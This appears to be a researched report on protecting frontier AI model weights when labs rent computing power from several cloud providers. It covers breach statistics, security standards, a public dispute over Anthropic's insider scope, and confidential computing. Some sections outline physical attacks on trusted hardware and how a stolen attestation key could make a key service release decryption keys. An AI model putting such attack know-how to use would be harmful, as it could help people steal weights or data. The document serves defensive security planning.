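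Data on misconfigurations from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives a different order. Misconfigurations are unsafe settings, such as a firewall that lets in too much traffic. Google Cloud had the lowest rates in four of six categories and AWS had the highest in five. IT Brief New Zealand describes a report that attributes AWS's higher rates to its wider range of services and settings, which give users more chances to make mistakes. Google did better partly because it had fewer services and, in some areas, safer default settings.

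AWS does well on one measure and badly on the other. Both measures mostly reflect how customers set up and maintain their systems, and neither tests the provider's own staff, buildings or control plane. A smaller cloud may also attract customers with older software or smaller security teams, which could explain some of the 13%.

The Atlantic Council warns, however, that newer clouds specialising in AI may lack the mature security operations of the largest companies, and that a shortage of AI chips may lead customers to put quick access ahead of security. This is relevant to Anthropic, which has signed contracts with several smaller providers while short of computing power. But a small provider that rents out whole clusters may offer far fewer services than AWS, which leaves less to misconfigure. An outsider can't tell which effect is larger at a particular company.

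### More systems for the same security staff

Adding a second provider may make the first less secure, because the lab's security staff have more to look after. The basic formula leaves this out by treating the first provider's risk as fixed. If the extra work raises the risk at each provider from 1% to 1.5%, the total risk from two providers is 3.0% instead of 2.0%.

Each added provider probably makes theft more likely. The NSA warns that when separate teams each run one cloud, they may configure their systems differently and leave gaps that attackers can exploit. Staff may also overlook permissions that are too broad, because each provider defines permissions differently. Iorga and colleagues add that few people know several clouds well, so the same specialists end up designing sign-in systems, standardising logs and handling incidents. They expect this to slow the detection of attacks.

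This evidence is limited because neither document measures how often multi-cloud systems suffer breaches. The NSA was giving practical guidance, and Iorga and colleagues collected problems from an open working group of people in industry, government, universities and civil society. The group sorted these problems into 23 areas. Both documents give plausible explanations, but these don't show whether the added risk is large.

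A well-funded lab can hire more specialists and automate some of the work. The NSA recommends using the same access rules in every cloud, collecting logs in one place and setting up systems from shared code. A single sign-in service for all clouds also makes users' activity easier to see, but the NSA notes that it can become a single point of failure for every account. An attacker who took over the service might be able to reach the weights at whichever provider had the weakest remaining protections.

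The NSA also recommends redundancy across clouds, so that an outage or a destructive attack at one provider doesn't destroy an organisation's data. For model weights, this partly conflicts with RAND's advice to limit copies. A lab can follow both recommendations to some extent, because an encrypted backup whose key is kept elsewhere adds much less theft risk than a copy that is answering requests.

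### What happened at ordinary companies

Three studies comparing organisations that use one cloud provider with those that use several have conflicting results. A survey by the internet company Nominet, described in Dark Reading's *Multicloud Businesses Face Higher Breach Risk*, and another in Sophos' *The State Of Cloud Security 2020* both link using several providers to more security problems. A study by RiskRecon and Cyentia Institute, described in Cyentia Institute's *Cloud Risk Surface Report*, suggests the opposite.

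| Source | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Reading | 274 security and technology leaders at large US and UK organisations | Breaches in the past year, as reported by respondents | 52% of multi-cloud organisations, 24% of single-cloud ones |
| Sophos | 3,521 IT managers in 26 countries | Security incidents, as reported by respondents | Up to twice as many at multi-cloud organisations |
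| Cyentia Institute | 18,000 organisations and five million hosts (networked computers) | Rate of severe security weaknesses | Four times as high with one provider as with four; lower still with eight |

The gap in the Nominet survey is too large to be explained by chance, even though only about 80 respondents used a single cloud. The bigger problem is that companies with several clouds probably differ in other ways. They may hold more data, run more systems or have acquired other companies and their technology. Suppose companies with many systems have a 55% chance of a breach each year and companies with few have a 20% chance, however many clouds they use. If 90% of multi-cloud companies have many systems and only 10% of single-cloud companies do, their breach rates would be about 52% and 24%, as in the survey. That is an extreme imbalance, so other differences may explain only part of the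 gap, but Dark Reading mentions no adjustment for them.

Nominet's survey respondents may also not have been typical. Google Cloud was their most popular provider, used by 56%, while only 32% used AWS. RiskRecon and Cyentia Institute found that Amazon hosted about eight times as many internet-facing systems as Google, though the two sets of figures measure different things.

Sophos had a much larger sample, but a "security incident" can be far less serious than stolen data. "Up to twice as many" is also the top of a range, not an average. Companies with better monitoring may report more incidents because they notice more of them.

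The RiskRecon and Cyentia result doesn't rely on self-reporting, but it measures weaknesses rather than breaches, and it gives their rate rather than their total number. A company with 100 hosts and an 8% rate has eight severe weaknesses, while a company with 1,000 hosts and a 2% rate has 20, which gives an attacker more to choose from. Companies with four or eight providers may also have larger budgets and better security teams, which would lower the rate even if the extra clouds didn't help.

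All three studies involve companies that sell security products or services and that therefore have an interest in making cloud security look like a serious problem. The results probably disagree because the studies measure different things in different kinds of companies. The commercial interest doesn't explain the disagreement, since all three studies share it.

### How similar are AI labs?

Like staff at ordinary companies, AI lab staff have to manage permissions, keys and logs in several unfamiliar systems. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, poor access management and missing logs affected 80–98% of accounts on each of the three largest clouds. A careful lab should do better, but a lab with bad habits would probably repeat them with every provider it used. This risk belongs partly with the 5% in the first example, because changing providers wouldn't remove it.

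The comparison is poor in other respects. An ordinary company may keep its email with one provider and its customer database with another, so a breach at either exposes different data. A lab that serves the same model from three clouds keeps the same valuable file in all of them, which is much closer to the situation in the formula. The surveys could therefore understate how much an extra provider matters to a lab.

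The three studies could also overstate how much each added provider raises the risk of theft. Many company breaches come from forgotten servers and careless settings that any criminal can find by scanning the internet. A lab can keep the machines that hold its weights off the public internet and watch them far more closely than a retailer watches its web servers. The attackers who worry labs most are states and insiders, who can use routes that an internet scan would not reveal. None of the studies reports separately on these attackers.

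## Can a lab meet a weight-security standard on rented infrastructure?

Standards for weight security usually define success by which attackers a lab can stop. A cloud provider's staff are hard to classify under these standards. They don't work for the lab, but some can physically reach or remotely manage the machines it rents, and their employer may build competing models.

### RAND's five levels

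RAND gives a rough size for an operation by each of the five classes of attacker behind its security levels:

| Level | Attacker the lab should be able to stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
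| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At SL1 to SL4, the lab should be likely to stop the attacker. At SL5, RAND asks only that it plausibly could.

Renting becomes a serious problem at SL3, the first security level that covers insider threats. A provider's technician can have much of an insider's access, even though the lab did not hire or vet them. SL4 and SL5 also cover states that could recruit the technician.

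### What labs have promised and what the law requires

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers they are meant to stop: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The list excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources.

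Despite their similar names, RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 treat insiders differently. SL3 includes them, whereas ASL-3 covers only "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic calls people who have that access, or can request it, "sophisticated" insiders and excludes them from the standard.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers rented sites. Anthropic must document how its models meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. It requires partners to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logs, penetration testing and protection against insider threats. But many of the measures it describes in more detail apply to its own staff, such as requiring a second person to approve an employee's access to weights. The physical measures it lists mostly concern offices, and its examples of physical attacks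 are office break-ins and coercion of employees. Anthropic doesn't explain what a partner's protections against insiders consist of, though these matter most against the partner's own technicians.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but says it can't commit to this alone. For models that could automate research, its own plan includes ambitious security research and complete logs of all critical AI development. A lab that develops models on several clouds would probably need some of those logs from its providers.

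Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) recommends security levels that roughly follow RAND's, from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do. Google mostly runs its models in its own data centres, so how a standard treats a host's staff matters less there. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) defines its "High" security standard as a list of practices instead of a RAND level. OpenAI rents from several companies, so it has to rely on its providers to carry out many of those practices.

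Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree to protect the weights of their most capable models against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The measures include keeping a register of the devices and locations that hold weights, and limiting physical access to data centres. These duties fall on the developer, so a lab that rents data centre capacity has to require the physical protections in its contracts with providers.

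California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties", but it sets no minimum level of protection. The quoted phrase covers a cloud provider's staff whether or not they count as insiders.

### The dispute over ASL-3

In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, Oliver Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He reasoned that a lab's weights can be no more secure than its compute providers. With several providers, the limit is the least secure one that holds readable weights.

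Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. Habryka took this to include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because he saw no exception in the policy that covered them. He inferred that Claude's weights were in many ordinary data centres, because customers could use Claude in many cloud regions. He argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could give a team access to the machines and have someone alter the entry logs. The team could then extract the weights from a machine that was using them. He cited an Anthropic paper on how data centres could make this much harder, but said most of the measures it described were not yet standard.

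The regional evidence is only suggestive, because a cloud may process requests in another region. The bigger uncertainty is whether physical access to the servers is enough to reach customers' data. One commenter replied that AWS had designed its servers so that no employee, however senior, could reach that data. Habryka thought a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware still could.

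Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, responded that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka then asked him by email whether he was confident that a provider's executives couldn't extract the weights. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that a policy update of 14 May 2025 addressed the concern by putting sophisticated insiders out of scope.

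Clinton's two replies are compatible. Anthropic could apply every ASL-3 control at its providers without claiming that the controls would stop everyone who works there. But a reader who saw only the public reply might have expected more protection than the private one implies.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, first said that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. The two then disagreed about who counts as a sophisticated insider. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he meant people with authorised access to weights, and doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had it. He wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". He later added that he considered provider employees in scope if they had physical access to the machines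 but no authorised access to weights. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, but he said the judgement wasn't his to make.

The discussion therefore produced three possible definitions, with different results for a provider's staff:

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Provider's technician with access to the machines only | Provider's employee with authorised access to weights |
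|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Only people with authorised access to weights (Karnofsky) | In scope | Out of scope |
| Only Anthropic's own people (Habryka) | In scope | In scope |

Habryka also posted an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot, which classed provider staff as part of "third-party environments" and the supply chain, not as insiders. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, but the policy's wording somewhat supports this reading. Anthropic attached its footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees" and covered partners' environments in a separate clause. That clause required the standard to apply at a partner's site but didn't specify which people there Anthropic had to be able to stop. Karnofsky cited a definition of insider threats from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that he thought supported a broader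 meaning.

The 2025 wording fits Habryka's definition better than the others. But Anthropic would have broken its policy only if he is also right that a provider's team could extract the weights. Outsiders can't check that without knowing how Anthropic deploys its models. Habryka mainly wanted to know whether the company's written commitments predicted what it would do, and he didn't consider its choice especially reckless.

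Another commenter pointed out that excluding insiders is also a problem because criminals often break in by hijacking an employee's account. If Anthropic can't stop a sophisticated insider, it may also struggle to stop a criminal group using that insider's login, even though such groups are in scope. Each added provider could give criminals more accounts to try.

### What Anthropic's 2026 documents changed

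Karnofsky said he would push for the next policy to clarify the point or revise it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under the new policy, repeats the promise to protect weights against corporate espionage and again excludes sophisticated insiders. It still defines insiders by their access to systems that process weights, without specifying whether they have to work for Anthropic. The broadest of the three interpretations is therefore still the most literal.

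In the report, Anthropic says that ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and that defending against them would take more investment in security than it has made so far. Anthropic also calls its old lists of required controls too rigid, and now describes ASL-3 mainly by its aims and the attackers outside its scope. This makes protections easier to adapt to different clouds, but it leaves outsiders with fewer specific requirements to check.

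Some of the listed controls address risks from using several clouds. One stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside the approved area, which helps prevent forgotten copies. Another rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, even if the attacker has a valid password. Neither would necessarily stop a technician who was already inside the approved network or at the machine.

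Anthropic published a newer edition on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes offensive hacking by AI as the biggest cause of changes in the document, including in its appendix on weight security. The February wording may be out of date.

### When the host is a competitor

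Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI supply Anthropic with computing power and develop their own AI models. They could use stolen weights more easily than most thieves could, because they have the chips to run the model and engineers who could work out its architecture.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak, arguing with him on Twitter, said the chance that Microsoft had such a team was about zero. He argued that theft would be a serious crime that could send executives to prison, and that the damage to the company would far exceed the gain. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite facing huge penalties and having less to gain.

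He also described a case in which theft might look profitable. Suppose 30% of a company's share price depends on having the best model, stealing a rival's weights raises the chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and there is a 10% chance of getting caught. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value, so the theft is profitable only if getting caught would cost less than 30% of that value. This calculation leaves out prison, which the executives would face personally while shareholders received most of the gain.

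The hosts also risk losing contracts worth billions of dollars a year, but this deterrent would weaken near the end of a contract. If either side used the 90-day exit from the SpaceX agreements, for example, Anthropic would need some assurance that no copy of its weights stayed behind.

Commercial incentives do much more to deter a company's leaders from stealing than to deter one employee who acts alone or works for a foreign state.

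Under the recommendations in Anthropic's 2026 policy for models that automate AI research, companies in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. A lab could then keep weights with a competitor such as Google or Microsoft without having to prove that it could stop that company's executives from stealing them. It would still need protection against individual staff, because safety rules for companies would not make every technician trustworthy.

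The choice of definition also matters when a lab adds another competing host. If the standard excludes everyone with access to the machines, the lab can add hosts without promising to stop anyone new from stealing the weights, even though more people could. This makes the standard easier to meet on several clouds without making the weights any safer. If provider staff are in scope, each new host adds staff whom the lab has promised to stop and who control the building.

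### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for stopping top-priority state operations. It was written by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with lab security engineers, government specialists and data-centre companies. Clinton is named in the acknowledgements. The draft, version 0.1, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings. The aim is for labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

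The draft describes a private network isolated from the internet and all other outside networks. It may span several sites, joined by links that are each encrypted by two devices in a row from different makers. The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the systems that directly use the weights of the lab's most sensitive models, including for training and inference. Each enclave must fit in one facility. A lab may have several enclaves, but no network link may join them directly.

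Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so that an attacker who defeats every other protection still can't copy the weights out in a reasonable time. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that guards carry between sites.

The speed limit for outgoing data hasn't been chosen, but it might be strict. For the theft of a two-terabyte model to take a year, for example, the limit would have to be about 0.5 megabits per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that allows about 16,000 tokens a second, enough for around 300 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. The lab could serve more people by compressing the text or sending only final answers.

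Several enclaves weaken the limit. Suppose three enclaves hold the same model, each with the 0.5-megabit-per-second limit. An attacker inside all three could take a different third of the file from each and finish in four months instead of a year. To keep the theft time at a year, the lab would have to divide the original limit among the enclaves, leaving each with about 0.17 megabits per second.

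### What SL5 would mean for a rented site

The draft doesn't require the lab to own its buildings, but the site would look very different from an ordinary cloud data centre. The secure area needs unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against radio signals, and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. The draft also bans wireless devices. An ordinary public cloud would have trouble meeting the ban on outside connections, because its control plane usually manages many customers and sites over shared networks. The provider would probably have to build a separate control plane for the lab inside the private network.

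Anthropic's February report lists versions of Claude that run on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where all users need security clearances and work inside accredited networks. This partial precedent shows that a provider can host a lab's model in an isolated environment, but not that the environment meets the draft's rules, which also require new security features in AI chips.

The draft's rules clearly cover provider staff. Only people in its highest vetting category may enter the secure area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Anyone else, including a vendor's technician, needs a constant escort from someone in that category, and the lab must log everything the visitor does. This largely avoids the ASL-3 argument over who is an insider, because unescorted entry doesn't depend on a person's employer.

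More sites would require more of these trusted people. If two have to be present around the clock, each site needs at least nine full-time staff in the highest category, assuming 40-hour weeks and no holidays. Twelve sites would need just over 100. Each of these people would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service, and the authors doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

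Suppliers must also pass the lab's security terms down to their subcontractors, and the lab should investigate suppliers as far as four or five steps down the supply chain. This matters for contracts like Anthropic's, in which a provider may lease the building from one company and rent chips from another. The lab would still need to inspect or test what it can, because a contractual duty doesn't show that a distant subcontractor has complied.

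Under the draft, the lab's own security chief or a site security manager certifies each facility. The draft leaves open whether this gives real assurance compared with government approval. A lab with several providers might be tempted to approve a weaker site because it badly needs the chips.

### Which kinds of spreading would the draft allow?

How well a lab can meet the standard depends heavily on how it divides work between providers. In each of the three arrangements below, every site that handles the weights has to meet the full standard.

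| Arrangement | Under the SL5 draft |
|---|---|
| Train at one provider, serve from another | Possible for use inside the lab, with the finished weights carried on encrypted media |
| Keep each model at a different provider | Possible, with little need to move weights |
| Split one training run between providers | Impractical with frequent exchanges; possible if the run moves from site to site |

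Separating training from serving needs only one large transfer for each finished model. But the private network has no outside connections, so a lab couldn't sell customers direct access to a protected model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It could still sell models it considers less dangerous from ordinary clouds. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it.

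Keeping each model at a different provider suits the draft best, because each enclave can hold its own model. This requires extra buildings and trusted staff, and the lab may not be able to use spare chips at one provider for a model kept at another.

A single training run is much harder to split across sites. At the illustrative speed limit, one two-terabyte exchange would take a year. Carrying a two-terabyte drive on a six-hour journey averages about 740 megabits per second, but the sites would have to wait six hours for each exchange or carry on with old information. With one delivery a day, a 90-day run would have about 90 exchanges instead of many thousands.

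Moving the whole run from one site to the next would need only one delivery per move, but the lab couldn't combine the speed of both sites.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to divide among sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange updates to the weights once a day on physical media. A site that only produced the model's attempts at tasks could send out about 1.4 billion tokens a day at the illustrative limit. But if new weights arrived daily, the attempts would come from a version up to a day old. Whether this arrangement would be enough would depend on the training method and the size of the run.

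According to the paper, distributed training may prove infeasible under its rules or need methods very different from current ones. The paper also leaves open whether long-distance network links can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If such links can be made secure, the requirement to use physical media may be relaxed. If not, the requirement will probably severely limit distributed training or rule it out. The paper asks other researchers for evidence and alternative designs.

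## Can encryption and hardware isolation keep the provider out?

Encryption protects a stored weight file only until a machine loads it. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights after that, using special hardware that isolates a running program from the machine's owner, usually by encrypting its memory. In principle, a lab could then use a provider's machine without letting the provider read what is on it.

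### Starting a model on a machine the lab doesn't trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for serving a model this way. Pattern Labs is a security company, since renamed Irregular. For one model, the sequence is roughly as follows:

1. The lab encrypts the weights, stores the file with the provider and puts the decryption key in a key service.
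2. The provider starts a protected area on one of its machines, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware computes a hash of the software that loads there. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The protected area creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the hashes and the public key.
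4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list the lab has approved.
5. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. The provider's network carries the message, but only the protected area has the private key that opens it.
6. The protected area decrypts the weights in its own memory, and the model starts to answer requests.

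In an ordinary rental, a machine can get the key if it belongs to the right account. With hardware isolation, it must also show that its hardware is genuine and that it is running the lab's approved software.

The isolation has to cover both the AI chip and the ordinary processor (CPU) that manages it. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, built such a system on an NVIDIA H100. Its paper *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that the program on the CPU handles the weights before they reach the AI chip. If either is unprotected, an attacker can read the weights there.

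### What the provider could still do

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what the company's version of confidential computing covers and excludes. The table combines that list with the risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

| What someone at the provider might try | Effect of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Read a running machine's memory with administrator tools | Blocks it |
| Copy the stored weight file | Leaves them with an encrypted file |
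| Alter the lab's software before it starts | The key service sees the wrong hash and withholds the key |
| Take the key from a key service the provider runs | No protection |
| Exploit a flaw in the chip or in the lab's approved code | No protection |
| Attach a device to the hardware | Outside what NVIDIA promises to stop |
| Switch off the machine or block its network | No protection |

The key service is the easiest part to get wrong. Using the provider's own is most convenient, but it gives the provider both the encrypted file and the means to decrypt it. A thief who takes over the lab's administrator account could also edit the service's rules to grant themselves the key. A lab can run its own key service instead, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is hard to build one securely and to check attestations correctly. For models that need SL4 or SL5 protection, they interpret RAND's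 advice as requiring a key that never leaves the protected hardware.

Attestation proves which program is running, but it doesn't prove that the program is safe. If the lab approves code with a bug that leaks the weights, the hardware will still run it. The lab also has to withdraw its approval when it finds a bug, because otherwise an attacker could start the old version, receive the key and exploit the bug. Bugs and approvals are easier to manage if the program is small and rarely changes.

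The provider may also supply some of the software inside the protected area. Hazy Research points out that a customer who wants protection from the provider must be able to inspect this code or replace it with their own.

### NVIDIA's chips

NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics chip to support confidential computing, and the feature first shipped in 2023, according to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. In the newer Blackwell generation, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the chip's signed report together with measurements from the Intel or AMD processor beside it, as NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains.

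Outsiders have found this system hard to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together the design from scattered and incomplete documents. Only one component, the GPU's kernel module, was open source. The researchers modified this module to run experiments and reported the security problems they found to NVIDIA. They could make only informed guesses about the parts they couldn't test.

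Hazy Research describes all code and data on the H100 as encrypted, but Jang says access controls, not encryption, protect the chip's memory while it runs. She adds that some control data stays readable and that the timing of memory transfers could reveal information. If Jang is right, the H100 should stop an administrator from reading data by giving it commands, but would do less against someone able to tap its memory directly.

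### Google's and Amazon's chips

A Google representative told a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the chip, according to Jang. The next month, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) described a "hardened TPU platform" with security comparable to a typical TEE. Both statements can be true, because a platform can block administrators' access without encrypting the chip's memory.

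Google built this platform for its own service, which processes personal data from people's devices. The platform gives administrators no access to that data, even in an emergency. An outside auditor reviewed the design, but Google's internal systems check the attestations. The platform may not be available to a lab that rents TPUs. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced additions to Google Cloud's confidential computing products in June, and the only AI chips it named were NVIDIA's. A customer as large as Anthropic could still have a private arrangement.

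Amazon relies on its Nitro System, the hardware and management software underneath its rented machines. AWS says there is "no mechanism for any Amazon employee to access" a customer's Nitro machine, including machines with Trainium chips (AWSInsider, 2024). The security company NCC Group reviewed Nitro's security claims in 2023. In 2025 AWS added a way for customers to verify a machine's software before AWS's key service releases a key. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an account of a company talk, says this covers machines with AI chips. AWS (2026) also lists a new component that isolates virtual machines from each other, and says it has verified this isolation mathematically.

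That doesn't resolve Habryka's worry in the ASL-3 dispute, which was about a team with unlimited access to the hardware. AWS's main promise about Nitro concerns access through AWS's own systems. AWS treats memory encryption as an additional defence against physical attacks, and Jang found no public documentation that the Trainium chips themselves have it.

| | NVIDIA GPUs | Google TPUs | Amazon Trainium |
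|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection from the host | Isolation in the GPU, joined to a protected CPU | Google's hardened platform | Nitro System |
| Encryption of the AI chip's memory | Not on the H100 (Jang) | None documented (Jang) | None documented (Jang) |
| Who vouches for the machine | NVIDIA, with Intel or AMD | Google | AWS |
| Offered to cloud customers | Yes | Not among the products announced in June 2026 | Yes |
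| Outside scrutiny | Academic experiments | Audit of the design | Review of Nitro in 2023 |

Google designed the protection for its TPUs and Amazon designed it for Trainium, so on each company's own cloud, the protection is supposed to keep out its designer. When Amazon hosts NVIDIA chips, NVIDIA vouches for the AI chip, so a dishonest host would have more to overcome. Google Cloud now lets customers of one confidential computing product have Intel verify attestations, which helps with the same problem, but only for the hardware that product supports.

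Anthropic Direct could separate the two roles for TPUs, because other companies would run the sites. But Google's published design depends on Google's internal key store and authentication service, and Google doesn't explain whether the design would work in another company's building.

### Three systems to build and check

A lab that uses all three kinds of chip has to build this protection separately for each, because each needs its own loading software, list of approved hashes and way of checking signatures. When the lab finds a flaw in a program that runs on all three, it has to remove the old version from three lists. If it misses one, an attacker could still use the flawed version on that kind of chip.

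Like Habryka, Jang argues that the weakest site limits a lab's security, and she adds that the weakest chip does too. In the earlier example, three providers had yearly risks of 1%, 1% and 3%. Suppose confidential computing removes two thirds of the risk wherever a lab uses it (an invented figure). Protecting only one of the 1% providers lowers the total risk from 4.9% to 4.3%. Protecting only the 3% provider lowers it to 3.0%, and protecting all three lowers it to 1.7%. The lab gains most from protecting the provider with the highest original risk, which may not be the one with the best hardware.

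A lab could also keep its most valuable models on the chips with the best protection, but it would then give up some of the flexibility that led it to use several providers.

### The 2025 attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the processors that confidential computing relies on. Each used a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

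| Attack | Result | Access and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Extracted a key that Intel's SGX technology uses for attestation | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory; under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Read protected data on Intel SGX and defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP | Brief physical access to a server with DDR4 memory; about $50 |
| TEE.fail | Extracted secret keys from newer Intel and AMD systems and undermined attestation for NVIDIA GPUs | Physical access to a server with DDR5 memory; under $1,000 |

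Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is a fair description, but it means a lab can't rely on these products to stop its cloud provider from carrying out such an attack. The provider's technicians already have physical access, and the equipment costs less than many laptops.

These attacks don't show that a frontier model is easy to copy. The researchers targeted the memory of ordinary processors and did not report taking weights from a GPU. But someone with a stolen attestation key could make an unprotected machine look genuine, and a key service that accepted it would release the key that decrypts the weights. A server at the least guarded site could therefore help an attacker obtain a model stored elsewhere. A lab could reduce this danger by releasing keys only to individual machines it has registered, at sites it has checked.

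### What the SL5 draft asks of chips

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or physically attacks the chip. In the SL5 draft, the AI chip controls which parts of its memory the host can reach, and the host can't override this. The chip stores its keys where the host can't read them, encrypts data sent to other AI chips, and runs only signed code. It must also resist or detect tampering wherever readable data exists, and may respond by erasing the data.

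Today's commercial chips reportedly fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on the protected CPU, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. TEE.fail is a physical attack on the kind of CPU protection that the GPU depends on, so these two gaps make each other worse.

An AI chip runs many small operations in sequence. Even if the isolation worked perfectly, an attacker who controls the host might get data out by combining approved operations in an unapproved order. To prevent this, the chip could check the whole sequence, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, which doesn't require trusting the CPU. Alternatively, the lab could merge the operations into larger programs and verify those. This wouldn't require the chipmaker's help but could be harder for the lab to implement.

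Hardware changes take years, so the draft recommends that labs approach chipmakers while new chips are still being designed, then test a sample of delivered chips to confirm that the protections work. It does not settle whether suitable chips will be available in time. A lab using three kinds of chip would have to persuade three makers to add these protections, and two of those makers are also its cloud providers and competitors.

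### How much speed it costs

NVIDIA measured how much confidential computing reduced the output of Qwen 3.5, an openly available model with 397 billion weights, on a Blackwell Ultra server. It tested two input lengths and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. The reduction ranged from 1.0% to 7.5%. The average loss across the 14 tests was just under 4%, somewhat worse than the 98% performance advertised in the article's subtitle.

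At a 4% loss, a lab using 100,000 chips would need about 4,000 more to do the same work. That is expensive for a company short of computing power, but it probably wouldn't stop the company from using the technology. NVIDIA has an interest in a low number, and it improved some of the serving software to reduce the slowdown. The result also may not hold for TPUs or Trainium, which use different protections.

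### What labs have deployed

The most relevant public statement from a frontier lab is more than a year old. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) said the company was "working on" a system based on the design it had published with Pattern Labs. A small trusted program would decrypt the weights, send them to the AI chip and run only code that several engineers had reviewed. Most of the serving software would run outside this program and have no access to the decrypted weights.

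This version would not have kept the provider out. Not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, and the features for sharing encrypted memory with them were not well established. In the meantime, Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines. The trusted program would therefore protect the weights from flaws in Anthropic's serving software, but a malicious provider could still attack through the hypervisor or physical access to the servers. Anthropic may have closed some of these gaps since.

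Other companies have systems in use, but these mainly protect users' data. Google's service protects the data of people using its Gemini models, whose weights Google already owns. Cohere, a smaller AI developer, offers a service in which neither it nor its infrastructure provider should be able to read a customer's prompts, according to its *Security Model*. The same kind of isolation could hide a lab's weights from a host, but only if the lab also keeps the decryption key from the host.

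OpenAI called for confidential computing on AI chips in 2024, and Google DeepMind included it in the highest security level of its first safety framework that year, according to Jang. Both labs evidently consider the technology important, but this doesn't establish that they have deployed it for their best models.

Effective encryption and hardware isolation could also encourage labs to put weights in more places. NVIDIA already promotes a design that lets frontier model developers deliver encrypted weights to customers' own data centres. Many of those sites would probably have weaker physical security than a large cloud provider, and current chips offer little protection against someone with physical access to them.

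### Training is harder to protect

Public evidence for confidential computing mostly concerns inference. Anthropic and Pattern Labs explicitly exclude training from their design, and NVIDIA's speed test measured only inference. Jang writes that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, doesn't support confidential computing for large-scale training and that Blackwell is only beginning to address this.

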